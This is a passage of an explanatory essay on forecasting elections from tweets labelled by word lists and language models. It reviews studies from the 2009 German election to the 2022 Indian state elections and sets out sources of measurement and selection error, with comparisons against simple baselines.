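# Can Tweets Labelled by Language Models Stand In for the Opinion of an Electorate?

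## What labelled tweets would have to show about voters

Forecasting an election from social media means estimating how an electorate will vote from what people post, without asking them any questions. Most of the research uses Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) because for years researchers could download its short public messages, called tweets, in bulk. They have tried to forecast elections this way since 2010, at first mostly with lists of positive and negative words, and their record is poor. One reason is that people who post differ from people who vote. Another is that the word lists were crude, though the methods have since changed.

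A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can cheaply sort tweets into categories that a researcher describes in ordinary English. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) made 963,151 classifications of tweets for about $152. They estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on four questions can cost under $50, and they cite validation studies in which models matched or beat human coders.

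Polls are slower and more expensive than labelling tweets. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Costs*, count cost among the most important constraints on survey design. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, put the price of one respondent at more than $70 in the American National Election Study, a large academic survey, and at $5 to $25 in a telephone poll. They paid about $1.50 to have a person label a Twitter account, and less than a cent to have a model do it. Pollsters also face declining response rates, according to *Fake Surveys and Big Misses*, a trade-press article in Campaigns & Elections that also mentions polling misses in two 2026 primaries.

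Downloading tweets now costs more than labelling them. Cerina (2025) paid X $100 for every 10,000 tweets in *PoSSUM*, a protocol for polling X accounts with a language model. At that rate, 100,000 tweets cost $1,000, more than twenty times the price of labelling them. That is still cheap compared with a poll, but whether the tweets measure the same thing as a poll depends on the steps between a voter's preference and the final percentage.

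### From a preference to a percentage

Survey researchers have a standard scheme for finding where an estimate goes wrong, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to online data. It keeps the scheme's main division between measurement errors, in which the researcher misreads what a person thinks, and representation errors, in which the researcher observes the wrong people. Both can arise along these five steps: a person holds a preference, the person posts about it, a researcher collects the post, a model labels it, and the researcher totals the labels.

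A preference expressed in a tweet may not predict a vote. A forecast needs a person's vote intention, meaning what he or she would do on election day, including staying at home, and people change their minds between a tweet in September and a ballot in November. A forecast also needs a target population, the people a claim is about. For an election, these are the people who will vote, and nobody has a list of them beforehand. Fox News (2026) draws its poll samples from a list of registered voters, some of whom will not turn out. Before the American midterms of November 2026, polls on the national House vote had the Democrats about 9 points ahead, and the count was heading for a lead of about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of that error to pollsters' guesses about who would vote, since the people in most high-quality samples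 looked politically representative.

Many people never post on X. Cerina estimates that about 22% of Americans use it. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) gathered 15,160 valid Twitter handles from survey respondents and found that only 52.4% of them had sent at least one tweet. Sen and colleagues note that those who do post may keep quiet about opinions they expect to be unpopular on the platform.

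Leaving out voters who don't post causes selection bias only when the people who do post differ from the electorate in what the researcher wants to measure, here support for a candidate. If posters were younger than voters but backed the candidates in the same proportions, a count of posters would still give the right vote share. Collecting more tweets from the same sort of people does not reduce selection bias.

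A probability poll deals with this by selecting people at random instead of letting them volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the organisation turns volunteers away because they would probably be more interested in politics than the average American. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) shows that reaching everyone else takes persistence. The research firm SSRS drew 19,860 home addresses at random from the Postal Service's file and sent each a letter with two $1 bills visible through the envelope. Where several adults lived together, the letter asked for the one with the next birthday, so that the person most eager to talk about politics would not answer by default. Households that did not respond got a postcard, then another letter, then a paper questionnaire with a $5 bill. Of the 5,511 people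 who eventually took part, nearly half (2,694) answered on paper, from homes that had not taken up the online invitation. The survey ran from 30 January to 18 June and had a response rate of 30%.

People drawn at random can still decline to answer. Pew Research Center's July 2026 survey of its standing panel had a cumulative response rate of 3%, which counts people who declined to join the panel or dropped out as nonrespondents. Tyler and colleagues (2026), as quoted by the survey company Verasight, found that Trump supporters were less likely than others to respond to the 2020 American National Election Study. Polls therefore suffer from selection bias too. But a pollster knows which addresses received a letter and can follow up where nobody replied, while a researcher with a file of tweets has no list of the people who said nothing.

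How the researcher collects posts further affects who is in the sample. Sen and colleagues point out that a search for "Trump" picks up Melania Trump and trump cards, and misses anyone who writes only "the president". If teenagers call him something else, the search misses them too. Cerina warns that running a separate search for each candidate over-samples every candidate's supporters, which inflates the smaller parties, so he searches for all the candidates at once. He also searches for trending topics to find people who seldom discuss politics. The researcher also has to remove accounts held by companies, news outlets and bots, along with users who live abroad.

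A label is the category that a human coder or a language model assigns to a tweet or a whole account. It can record sentiment, which is whether the wording is positive, negative or neutral, or stance, which is whether the author is for or against a named person, party or proposal, whatever the tone. The tweet "Disgusting how the press treats Senator Jones" is negative, but its author is on Jones's side. Joseph and colleagues found a real example in tweets about the Covid lockdowns, where parents complained that home schooling exhausted them, although many of the same parents accepted the lockdowns as health policy. Stance does not establish vote intention either, because Jones's defender may be sixteen, live in another state, or stay at home on election day.

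A language model produces a label by continuing a text. It computes the probability of each possible next word fragment, writes one, and repeats. The researcher supplies a prompt that a category would naturally complete, made up of instructions, a list of the permitted categories, and the tweet. Pipal and colleagues also included two worked examples for each category and asked for the answers in a fixed format that another program could read into a table.

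Cerina prompts the model with an account's username, profile picture, self-description, stated location and a run of recent tweets. Under every heading, such as age, sex or vote in the last election, the model must write a short explanation and then pick one option. The options for the vote include not having voted. Cerina concedes that an account he found through a trending topic may contain nothing about politics. The model must still choose, so the label is a guess from whatever else it has, and it looks like any other entry in the finished table.

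Some labelling mistakes are inevitable, but mistakes that mostly go in one direction will distort a total, even over a million tweets. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three models, found that all three softened strong political judgments towards neutral on a stance task.

Before adding up the labels, the researcher must decide what to count, and the choice can change the result. Joseph and colleagues collected 485,906 tweets about Trump from 3,323 people, an average of 146 each. If every tweet counts equally, the most prolific people are counted hundreds of times. Counting each account once avoids this but requires a rule for people whose tweets point both ways. The researcher must then decide whether to include neutral labels, since leaving them out changes every percentage. The researcher may also weight the accounts so that each demographic group counts in proportion to its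 share of the population.

### Two errors in one number

A made-up election with two candidates shows how the errors combine. Suppose that 48% of voters support candidate A, but 52% of the accounts that post about the election do. A language model then labels 56.4% of those accounts as supporting A.

The estimate is 8.4 points too high. Of these, 4.0 points (52 minus 48) come from who posts and 4.4 (56.4 minus 52) from labelling error. A model could produce that labelling error by recognising 90% of A's supporters and mistaking 20% of everyone else for supporters. Out of 100 accounts, it would count 46.8 of the 52 real supporters and 9.6 of the 48 others. These error rates are respectable, but they raise the total by more than four points because the false supporters outnumber the missed ones. Without labelling errors, the estimate would be 52%, which would still predict the wrong winner.

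The two errors can also offset each other. In the table below, a different model misses more of A's supporters but wrongly labels fewer other people as supporters, and its total equals the true figure.

| Case | Voters for A | Posting accounts for A | Supporters labelled as such | Others labelled as supporters | Total from labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 48% | 52% | 90% | 20% | 56.4% | +8.4 |
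| Perfect labels | 48% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 52.0% | +4.0 |
| Errors that cancel | 48% | 52% | 84% | 9% | 48.0% | 0.0 |
| Same model, posters lean the other way | 48% | 44% | 84% | 9% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

One accurate forecast is weak evidence for a method. Anyone who saw only the third row would conclude that this method works, but at the next election A's supporters post less than their opponents and the forecast is 6 points out, even though the model labels the accounts exactly as well as before. To find out why the method succeeded the first time, a researcher has to check whether the labels are correct and whether the accounts represent the electorate.

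### What one might claim, and who claims it

How much these errors matter depends on what the number is used for. The most modest claim is that a certain percentage of the collected posts about A were favourable. For that claim, the search has to find the right posts and the labels have to be accurate, but who votes doesn't matter.

Tracking changes in public opinion requires more, but the estimated level can be wrong as long as the errors stay constant. Even constant rates of labelling error make changes look smaller, however. If support among posters in the example rises from 52% to 55%, the total from the labels rises from 56.4% to 58.5%, so a real change of 3 points appears as 2.1. A change in who posts is a more serious problem. After a good debate for A, A's supporters may tweet more, which raises A's measured support even though nobody has changed sides.

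Estimating vote shares is the strongest claim, because the level itself has to be right and every step in the chain affects it. Conventional polls set the standard, though not all were very accurate in 2026. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared the final polls of five organisations with the results in six close Senate races. Their average error in the margin between the candidates ranged from 2.10 points, for the *New York Times* and Siena, to 7.15, for Emerson. With two candidates, an error in one candidate's share counts double in the margin, so the example's 8.4-point error in share is a 16.8-point error in the margin. Even with perfect labelling, the remaining 4.0-point error in share is an 8.0-point error in the margin, which is larger than Emerson's.

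Researchers have taken four positions on how far up this scale labelled tweets can go. The oldest is that tweets mirror the vote closely enough for their number or tone to forecast a result. Critics reply that tweets do not predict elections, because posters are not a sample of voters and past successes owe much to luck and to choices forecasters made after the election. Cerina and Duch defend the newer view that a language model can turn accounts into something like survey respondents, and that statistical weighting can then make them represent the electorate, with results comparable to those of good polls. Others give priority to correcting the labels. They would have people code a random subset of the tweets and use it to adjust the model's totals. In the example, this could remove the 4.4 points of labelling error but not the 4.0 points that come from who posts.

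## The case that tweets mirror the vote

The first forecasters saw Twitter as a place where many people publicly volunteer the opinions that pollsters pay to collect. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, hoped that tweets could supplement or even replace telephone polls. Twitter users choose their own subjects and post soon after a debate or a scandal, so a researcher could follow opinion daily, on questions that no pollster had thought to ask. Noah Smith, one of the researchers, said in a press release, *Carnegie Mellon study of Twitter sentiments* (2010), that analysing tweets could become a cheap and rapid way to gauge opinion on at least some subjects, though the tools were still crude.

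O'Connor's team used a fixed list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. It included "will" as a mildly positive noun, so thousands of tweets scored as positive merely because they were about the future. The researchers argued that such mistakes matter little in a total because, with enough tweets, the errors cancel out. In a footnote they made an exception for errors that correlate with opinion, for example if some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse. Errors also fail to cancel when most of them go in one direction, as in the made-up election above.

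In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues claimed that counting the tweets that name each party predicts a national vote almost as well as polls do. In a longer version of the study, *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (2011), they accepted that Twitter users are not a representative sample, a problem that would remain even if errors cancelled perfectly, but argued that a forecast does not need one. Poll respondents report only their own intentions, while people on Twitter also discuss the news and answer one another, so their tweets may carry information about the rest of the electorate, much as a share price reflects what many traders know. Their leading example was the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results. Although the traders favour their own parties, the market's prices were closer to the result than large polls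 were 76% of the time.

Following the writer James Surowiecki, Tumasjan and colleagues listed what a crowd needs to judge well. Its members should know different things and judge independently, nobody should direct them, and some mechanism has to combine their judgements. In a market, prices do this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that blogs have no prices. Tumasjan and colleagues answered that followers and retweets (tweets that users forward to their own followers) serve as a substitute on Twitter. They cited an account whose following grew with the accuracy of its stock market forecasts.

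The comparison with a market is loose. Unlike a trader, a Twitter user loses no money by backing the wrong candidate, although the researchers could reply that markets with play money predict equally well. Retweeting is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a person who forwards a tweet repeats someone else's judgement instead of adding an independent one. In their German collection, 19.1% of the tweets were retweets. The researchers also likened followers to a price, but their forecast counted every tweet equally, regardless of how many followers its author had.

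### Counting mentions in Germany

Tumasjan's team collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, stopping eight days before the German federal election. Each tweet named one of the six parties in parliament or a prominent politician from one of them. The parties were the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Free Democrats (FDP), the Left and the Greens.

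The researchers machine-translated the tweets into English and measured sentiment with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that computes the share of a text's words in categories such as anger, certainty or money. They combined all the tweets about each politician into one text and scored it on twelve categories. Tweets about Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the SPD's candidate for chancellor, contained more tentative words than those about other politicians, which the researchers linked to his mixed signals about coalition partners. Tweets about the finance and economics ministers contained more words about work and money. Such matches are weak evidence, since an observer who knows the campaign can find a reason for almost any profile. Combining the tweets also made it impossible to tell which ones supported a politician and which attacked him.

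Tumasjan and colleagues counted the tweets that named each party and used each party's share of the mentions as its predicted share of the vote. They did not use the sentiment scores in the forecast, so an example tweet in the longer paper, "Only a matter of time until the SPD dissolves", counted towards the SPD's total like any other.

The ranking of the parties by mentions matched their ranking by votes. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and actual shares, was 1.65 percentage points. The largest miss was 3.3 points, for the Greens, and the smallest was 0.3, for the Left. The last polls from six research institutes had errors of 1.1 to 1.7 points, so the count of mentions was about as accurate as the least accurate poll.

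Many mentions of a party are hostile, so it is unclear why the number of mentions should follow the vote. The researchers described mentions as a measure of the attention a party attracts, and they had some evidence that people write most about the party they support. Of the messages from 57 accounts with "CDU" in their names, 83.9% referred to the CDU and 12.9% to the SPD. Of those from 82 accounts with "SPD" in their names, 81.9% referred to the SPD and 25.5% to the CDU. But local branches and politicians run many of these accounts, and they have every reason to advertise their own party. The researchers found that users in the whole collection also concentrated on one party each, but ordinary voters may write mostly about a party because it infuriates them.

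### The Pirate Party and the choice of dates

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had collected during the campaign. For the same parties and dates they found 178,825 mentions, against 102,666 in the original study. They could not account for the gap, because the original paper does not describe how its authors obtained the tweets. The parties' shares were still similar, and the error was even smaller, at 1.51 points.

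Then they added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which campaigned for internet freedom and had considerable support in forums, on blogs and on Twitter. It received 34.8% of the mentions, far more than any other party, but only 2.1% of the vote.

| Party | Mentions, Tumasjan and colleagues | Vote among six parties | Mentions with the Pirates, Jungherr and colleagues | Vote among seven parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
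| CDU | 30.1% | 29.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| CSU | 5.6% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| SPD | 26.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| FDP | 17.3% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Left | 12.4% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Greens | 8.0% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Pirates | not counted | not counted | 34.8% | 2.1% |
| MAE (points) | 1.65 | | 9.4 | |

Half of the total error in the seven-party count comes from the Pirates, whose share of mentions exceeded their share of the vote by 32.7 points. The other half follows from this because the shares have to add up to 100%, so the Pirates' mentions push every other party's share below its actual vote.

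The critics also objected to the dates. The original paper gave no reason for starting on 13 August, a Thursday of no importance in the campaign, or for stopping on 19 September. Jungherr's team left the Pirates out again and recalculated the error for other periods.

| Tweets posted in 2009 | Days | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 46 | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 38 | 1.51 |
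| 20 August to 19 September | 31 | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 24 | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 17 | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 10 | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3 | 3.34 |

The original dates gave the smallest error of the seven. Adding the last eight days of the campaign raised the error to 2.13 points, larger than that of any of the six polls.

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011), in *Where There is a Sea there are Pirates*, replied that their data and analyses supported the original conclusions. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, found the reply unconvincing. He said they now claimed that tweets should complement polls instead of replacing them, and that the forecast had not been their main finding. He pointed out that the title of their 2010 paper mentioned predicting elections. He was a little unfair about the polls, since that paper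 had already suggested that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting". But it also called Twitter a valid indicator of political opinion, a claim that the Pirate Party's case put in doubt.

The 2010 paper gives a rule for choosing its six parties, which is that they were the ones represented in parliament, so the critics overstated their case when they wrote that the reasons for the choice had not been made transparent. A forecaster could have applied this rule before the election, but it still uses votes from an earlier election to decide which parties to count, and it rules out any forecast for a new party. If mentions mirrored votes, the Pirates would have received about 2% of them and the rule would have been unnecessary. *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?* (Snurb, 2013), a set of notes on a later talk, reports Jungherr's explanation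 that the Pirates were prominent because of the kind of people who used Twitter in Germany at the time.

The choice of dates was a smaller problem. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reports that predicting each party would repeat its share from the previous German election gives an error of 3.75 points, and every period in the table has a smaller error than that. But the table weakens the claim that Twitter offers a real-time indicator of political sentiment. Among the periods that end on 19 September, the error grows as the period gets shorter, and the last three days give the worst estimate. The count came close to the election result only when it was averaged over several weeks, and only for parties already in parliament.

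### Mentions in other elections

A forecast of the May 2010 British general election had similar success. Tweetminster, a website that gathered political tweets, counted mentions of candidates in more than two million tweets and projected 35% for the Conservatives, 30% for Labour, 27% for the Liberal Democrats and 8% for everyone else. Research Live's *Tweetminster buzzing over election prediction* puts the forecast's average error at 1.75 points, the same as for Ipsos Mori, Populus and Harris, and lower than for YouGov and four other pollsters. Tweetminster wrote that the results were "too accurate to be accounted for by chance or coincidence".

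Tweetminster also tried to predict the winner in each constituency, but it was right only 69% of the time, in a country where many seats rarely change hands. It blamed the small samples, which averaged 677 tweets per constituency, and gave the example of Esther Rantzen, a well-known television presenter who stood in Luton South. People tweeted about her so much that Tweetminster predicted she would win, but she came fourth. More tweets would not have corrected the forecast, because people were tweeting about her for reasons that had little to do with how Luton would vote. Tweet counts overstated her support, as they did the Pirates', but the error didn't show in the national total because a single constituency hardly affects it.

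*More Tweets, More Votes* (DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues, 2013) covered 795 competitive races for the US House of Representatives in 2010 and 2012, so its result is less likely to be a fluke than one from a single election or constituency. It drew on the 542,969 tweets that named a candidate in a random sample of more than 3.5 billion, and compared each candidate's share of the mentions with their share of the vote. Candidates with more mentions tended to win more votes, even after the analysis accounted for incumbency, media coverage of the race, and the district's usual party leaning and demographics.

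With so many races, the result is unlikely to be luck, and it remains the best evidence that attention on Twitter is correlated with votes. But a correlation is not enough to estimate the vote. If candidates with 80% of the mentions typically received 55% of the vote and candidates with 20% received 45%, mentions and votes would be perfectly correlated, but a forecast that treated the share of mentions as the share of the vote would be off by 25 points. To convert mentions into votes, a researcher needs results from past races, and the conversion may not hold at the next election.

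### Sentiment and the polls

O'Connor's team tried to reproduce opinion polls instead of an election result. They searched a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 for those containing a keyword, such as "jobs" for the economy or "obama" for the president. For each day they divided the number of tweets with a positive word by the number with a negative word, then averaged this ratio over the preceding weeks because the daily figures fluctuated far more than any poll. They measured agreement with the polls by correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

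The sentiment of tweets containing "jobs", averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's poll of economic confidence. Averaging over 30 days and shifting the dates for the best fit raised it to 0.79. But with "job" in the singular the correlation fell to 0.10, and with "economy" it was 0.07. O'Connor and colleagues inspected some of the tweets but could not explain the difference. Without a poll to compare against, a researcher could not have known which of the three words to trust.

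They also tested whether tweets could predict the Gallup figure a month ahead. Forecasts from the tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the later poll. Forecasts from Gallup's own earlier figures did slightly better, at 0.804. Combining the two gave 0.810, so the tweets added almost nothing to the earlier polls.

The results on politics were mixed. The ratio for "obama" had a correlation of 0.725 with his job approval in 2009, but his approval fell fairly steadily that year, so any other measure that drifted downwards would also have correlated with it. The ratio's correlation with his support in the 2008 election polls was −0.08, which is almost no relationship, and this was the part of the study closest to forecasting a vote.

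The same data can be used to check the German method of counting mentions. In 2008, the number of tweets naming Obama correlated with his poll numbers at 0.79. But the number naming his opponent, John McCain, also correlated with Obama's poll numbers, at 0.74. The researchers suggested that people mentioned both men more when there was election news, and that most of the news in 2008 happened to favour Obama. If so, a rise in a candidate's mentions may mean that the other candidate is gaining.

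Later work replaced the general word list with methods that learn from examples. In *Every Tweet Counts?*, Ceron, Curini, Iacus and Porro (2014) had people read and code a sample of posts, then used a statistical method to estimate each category's share of the whole collection without labelling every post. They followed the online popularity of Italian political leaders through 2011 and estimated voting intentions for the French presidential run-off and legislative election of 2012. They reported a close match with surveys and with the French results, and found that forecasts improved as more people gave an opinion online. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), a forecast of that year's British election, counts the study among the more encouraging ones. The improvement only partly supports the original claim, because the method needed human coders and the sample was still limited to people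 who had chosen to post.

Beauchamp (2017), in *Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data*, went further by using polls to identify the words whose use in tweets rose and fell with a candidate's support. He fitted a statistical model to about 1,200 state polls from the 2012 American presidential campaign and more than 100 million political tweets that he could place in a state. The model's estimates tracked polls that he had kept out of the training data and to some degree predicted them.

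This avoids the problem of "job" and "jobs", because the model selects words by how well they predict the polls. Tweets used this way complement polls, as Tumasjan's team had proposed when making more modest claims, rather than measure opinion independently. They can fill gaps in the polling, such as days when nobody surveyed Ohio or states that pollsters ignored, but the method needs many polls to learn from. If those polls all underestimate a candidate, the model will underestimate him too.

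### Language models and two Indian elections

Large language models have revived the original idea. Unlike a word list, they can use context to identify which party a tweet is about and whether its tone is hostile, even when it praises one party and attacks another. Gujral, Awaldhi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Help Predict Elections?*, believed theirs was the first attempt to predict an election with a large language model. They added up tweets, whereas some other researchers use language models to imitate a poll and then weight the accounts, so their study tests the old approach with better labels.

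The study covers the early 2022 elections for the state assemblies of Punjab and Uttar Pradesh. The researchers searched for the names, accounts and hashtags of the parties and their leaders, and collected 403,917 tweets from 1 February to 8 March. After they removed duplicates, 241,301 remained. They gave each tweet to two freely available models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, and prompted them to identify the party and the state and to score the sentiment from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Llama 2 had to choose one party per tweet, while Zephyr could name several and score each separately.

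The researchers used five formulas to convert these scores into vote shares. The simplest is the German method, a party's share of all mentions. Two others use only positive mentions, either counting them or adding up their scores. The remaining two do the same with negative mentions and credit a party with the criticism that its opponents receive. The forecast is the plain average of all five, because each formula on its own gave inconsistent results when the researchers compared it with the actual vote. As printed, the formulas for negative mentions would give shares that total 300% in a four-party race, so the researchers must have rescaled the results to get the published figures. They do not explain why criticism of one party should turn into votes for the others in equal measure.

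Both models correctly put the Aam Aadmi Party first in Punjab and the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) first in Uttar Pradesh. The next table gives the average error across parties, calculated from the vote shares that Gujral and colleagues report.

| State | Llama 2 | Zephyr | Opinion polls | Exit polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab (4 parties) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Uttar Pradesh (6 parties) | 11.3 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

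The researchers conclude that their method performs as well as the polls or better, but in Uttar Pradesh its errors were about twice as large as the polls'. The Samajwadi Party won 32% of the vote there, while the models' estimates were 9% and 15%. Congress won 2%, and the estimates were 21% and 16%. Part of the error may come from the search terms, which included Rahul Gandhi, a Congress leader known throughout India. Because the prompts offered only two states, a tweet about him from anywhere in the country could be counted as support for Congress in Uttar Pradesh.

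Even the better result in Punjab depends on a doubtful comparison. The researchers took each pollster's published range for a party and converted its midpoint into a percentage. This gives the Aam Aadmi Party 85% in one poll, which is implausible as a share of the vote but plausible as a forecast of about 100 of the 117 seats. The poll figures therefore seem to be shares of seats, while the paper compares them with shares of the vote. In Uttar Pradesh, the paper treats the exit polls' 61% for the BJP as a 20-point error because the party won 41% of the vote. But the BJP won 255 of the 403 seats, or 63%, so the figure was almost right as a forecast of seats.

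The study was not a forecast. It appeared in May 2024, more than two years after the results, and used models released in 2023. The models' training data may have included text about the outcome, and they were prompted to use all their knowledge of Indian politics. Tweet collection also continued for more than two weeks after Punjab voted on 20 February. Broadcasters published exit polls for both states on 7 March, so people tweeting on the last day could already have read who was likely to win.

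## The case that tweets do not predict elections

Sceptics first question what should count as a forecast. Someone who already knows the result can try several search terms, dates and formulas and keep whichever comes closest, perhaps without meaning to cheat. In *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello (2011) therefore asked forecasters to settle their method before the vote, including the dates of collection, the keywords and other cleaning steps, the algorithm and its settings, and how to interpret the output. In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello added that they should also publish the forecast before the election, because only that can rule out the possibility that the result influenced their choices.

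Metaxas and colleagues describe an earlier test of Google searches, in which search volume correctly predicted 81% of the winners in one group of American congressional races in 2008 but 34% in the same group in 2010. A researcher who had only the 2008 data could have published a paper reporting that the method worked.

Even 81% was a poor score, because always picking the incumbent would have done better. Incumbents won 91.6% of the races they entered in 2008 and 84.5% in 2010. Always picking the incumbent is a baseline forecast, a simple prediction made without tweets or searches that a method has to beat before anyone can credit the data. For vote shares, Gayo-Avello proposed a baseline that repeats each party's share from the previous election. Comparison with a baseline can also show how little tweets add to a model that contains other information. One model of the 2010 races in *A meta-analysis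 of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* picked 81.5% of the winners from facts such as party and incumbency, and 83.8% once it included the candidates' tweets.

### Obama wins Texas

Gayo-Avello tried the published methods on the 2008 US presidential election. He collected tweets from 1 June to 3 November that named the candidates or their running mates, kept those he could place in a county, assigned each user a vote, and totalled the votes by state. Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011) report in *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter* that every published method overstated Obama's victory so much that it gave him Texas, which John McCain won comfortably. The forecast winner was still correct, so checking only who became president would have missed this error.

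Counting tweets predicted the election results with a mean absolute error of 15.9 points, and scoring their sentiment with a word list reduced the error to 13.1 points. Assuming that the same states would repeat their previous election results gave an error of 5.9 points.

He could also check the labels, because a website called TwitVote had asked people to announce their votes on election day with a hashtag. The word list was right for 88.8% of the users it labelled as Obama voters and 17.7% of those it labelled as McCain voters. About 86% of the people on TwitVote had voted for Obama, so assigning votes at random in that proportion would have been right about 86% of the time for Obama and 14% for McCain. The word list was therefore only slightly better than guessing, and counting mentions was worse than guessing for both candidates.

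Part of the error came from the users' ages. Gayo-Avello matched names and counties with public records to find the ages of about 2,500 users, most of whom were between 18 and 44. Weighting these users by each age group's turnout in 2004 reduced the error from 13.1 points to 11.6, still about twice the baseline's.

### Six Senate races in 2010

Metaxas and colleagues repeated the exercise on six contested Senate races. For the January 2010 special election in Massachusetts, they had 234,697 tweets, nearly all that named either candidate. For the five races in November, they had 13,019 tweets from a random sample of Twitter in the final week.

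They used the German method of counting mentions and a second method that added the positive tweets about a candidate to the negative tweets about the opponent, then divided by all the positive and negative tweets about either candidate. The table gives the Democrat's share of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

| Race | Actual share | From tweet counts | From sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
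| Massachusetts | 47.6% | 53.9% | 46.5% |
| Colorado | 50.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Nevada | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| California | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Kentucky | 44.3% | 4.7% | 43.1% |
| Delaware | 58.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% |
| MAE (points) | | 17.1 | 7.6 |

Each method predicted three of the six winners correctly, as random guessing would on average. Predicting the winner is also a poor test of accuracy. The tweet count was off by 39.6 points in Kentucky but still predicted the winner, while in Massachusetts it was off by 6.3 points and predicted the wrong candidate.

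In his later review, Gayo-Avello calculated that using past vote shares as the prediction in these states would have given an error of 8.85 points. Counting tweets gave a much larger error, but sentiment analysis gave a slightly smaller one, which a supporter could take as a modest success.

The sentiment method's advantage of 1.3 points per race is weak evidence. It adds up to 7.6 points over all six races, so a single bad miss could have erased it. The method was off by only 1.2 points in Kentucky. If it had been off by 8.8 points there, its average error would have equalled the baseline's, and it missed by more than that in Colorado and Delaware. The researchers also tried two methods, and the better of two is more likely to beat a baseline by luck than one chosen in advance.

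The baseline was easy to beat. Senators serve six years, so the previous result often involved different candidates in a different political climate, and the researchers had picked close contests. Predicting a tie in every race would have given an average error of 4.1 points, less than half the baseline's and well below the sentiment method's. Gayo-Avello and colleagues report that professional polls are usually off by 2 or 3 points.

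The sentiment forecast for Massachusetts was only 1.1 points out, but errors in the labels are another reason to suspect luck. To check the labels, Metaxas and colleagues read 2,259 tweets from local users and recorded whether each supported or opposed the Republican, Scott Brown, or the Democrat, Martha Coakley. The word list's labels matched theirs on 895 tweets, or 40%. (Their own figure of 36.85% gives equal weight to each of their five categories.) Labelling every tweet as positive would have been right for 46%. The word list marked more of the tweets attacking Brown as positive than as negative. Of the 925 tweets in an organised smear campaign against Coakley, it marked 369 as positive and only 344 as negative.

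The scores also had little relation to individual users' politics. The researchers compared about 14,000 users' sentiment towards the candidates with the voting records of the members of Congress those users followed. The strongest correlation was −0.18, which was in the expected direction but close to zero.

A researcher could also easily report a false success from the Massachusetts data. Over the whole collection, Brown had 53.25% of the mentions, and he won with 51.9% of the vote. But a third of his mentions came in the ten hours after the election, when people were discussing his victory, and his share of mentions before election day was 46.1%.

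### Faults across the literature

Gayo-Avello surveyed the research in 2012 and found no paper that had predicted a future result. The papers all explained after the vote how a forecast could have worked. Tweetminster did make a projection for the 2010 British election, but it came from a website rather than a paper.

The studies also differed in what they counted as a vote. Some counted tweets, others counted accounts, and those that used sentiment did so in different ways. They then compared the totals with polls, vote shares or seats. Each of these choices might be defensible, but together they give a researcher many chances to find a match.

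Only two of the studies in the 2013 review tried to correct for who was tweeting, one by age and the other by political leaning. None removed spam or propaganda. Researchers who left their data uncorrected argued that their good results proved the method could tolerate noise and bias. But most of these results came from a single election each, and later attempts to repeat them usually produced worse predictions.

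Failures were also less likely to be published, a problem known as the file-drawer effect. Suppose sixteen teams each forecast four two-way races by tossing coins. On average, one team will get all four right. If only that team publishes, readers will see a perfect record and not know about the other fifteen.

The 2013 review compares the methods with a common baseline. In the next table, all figures are average errors in percentage points.

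| Election | Repeating the last result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | none |
| US Senate, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | none |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| French president, 2012 | 4.70 | none | 3.26 |
| French parliament, 2012 | 4.68 | none | 2.38 |

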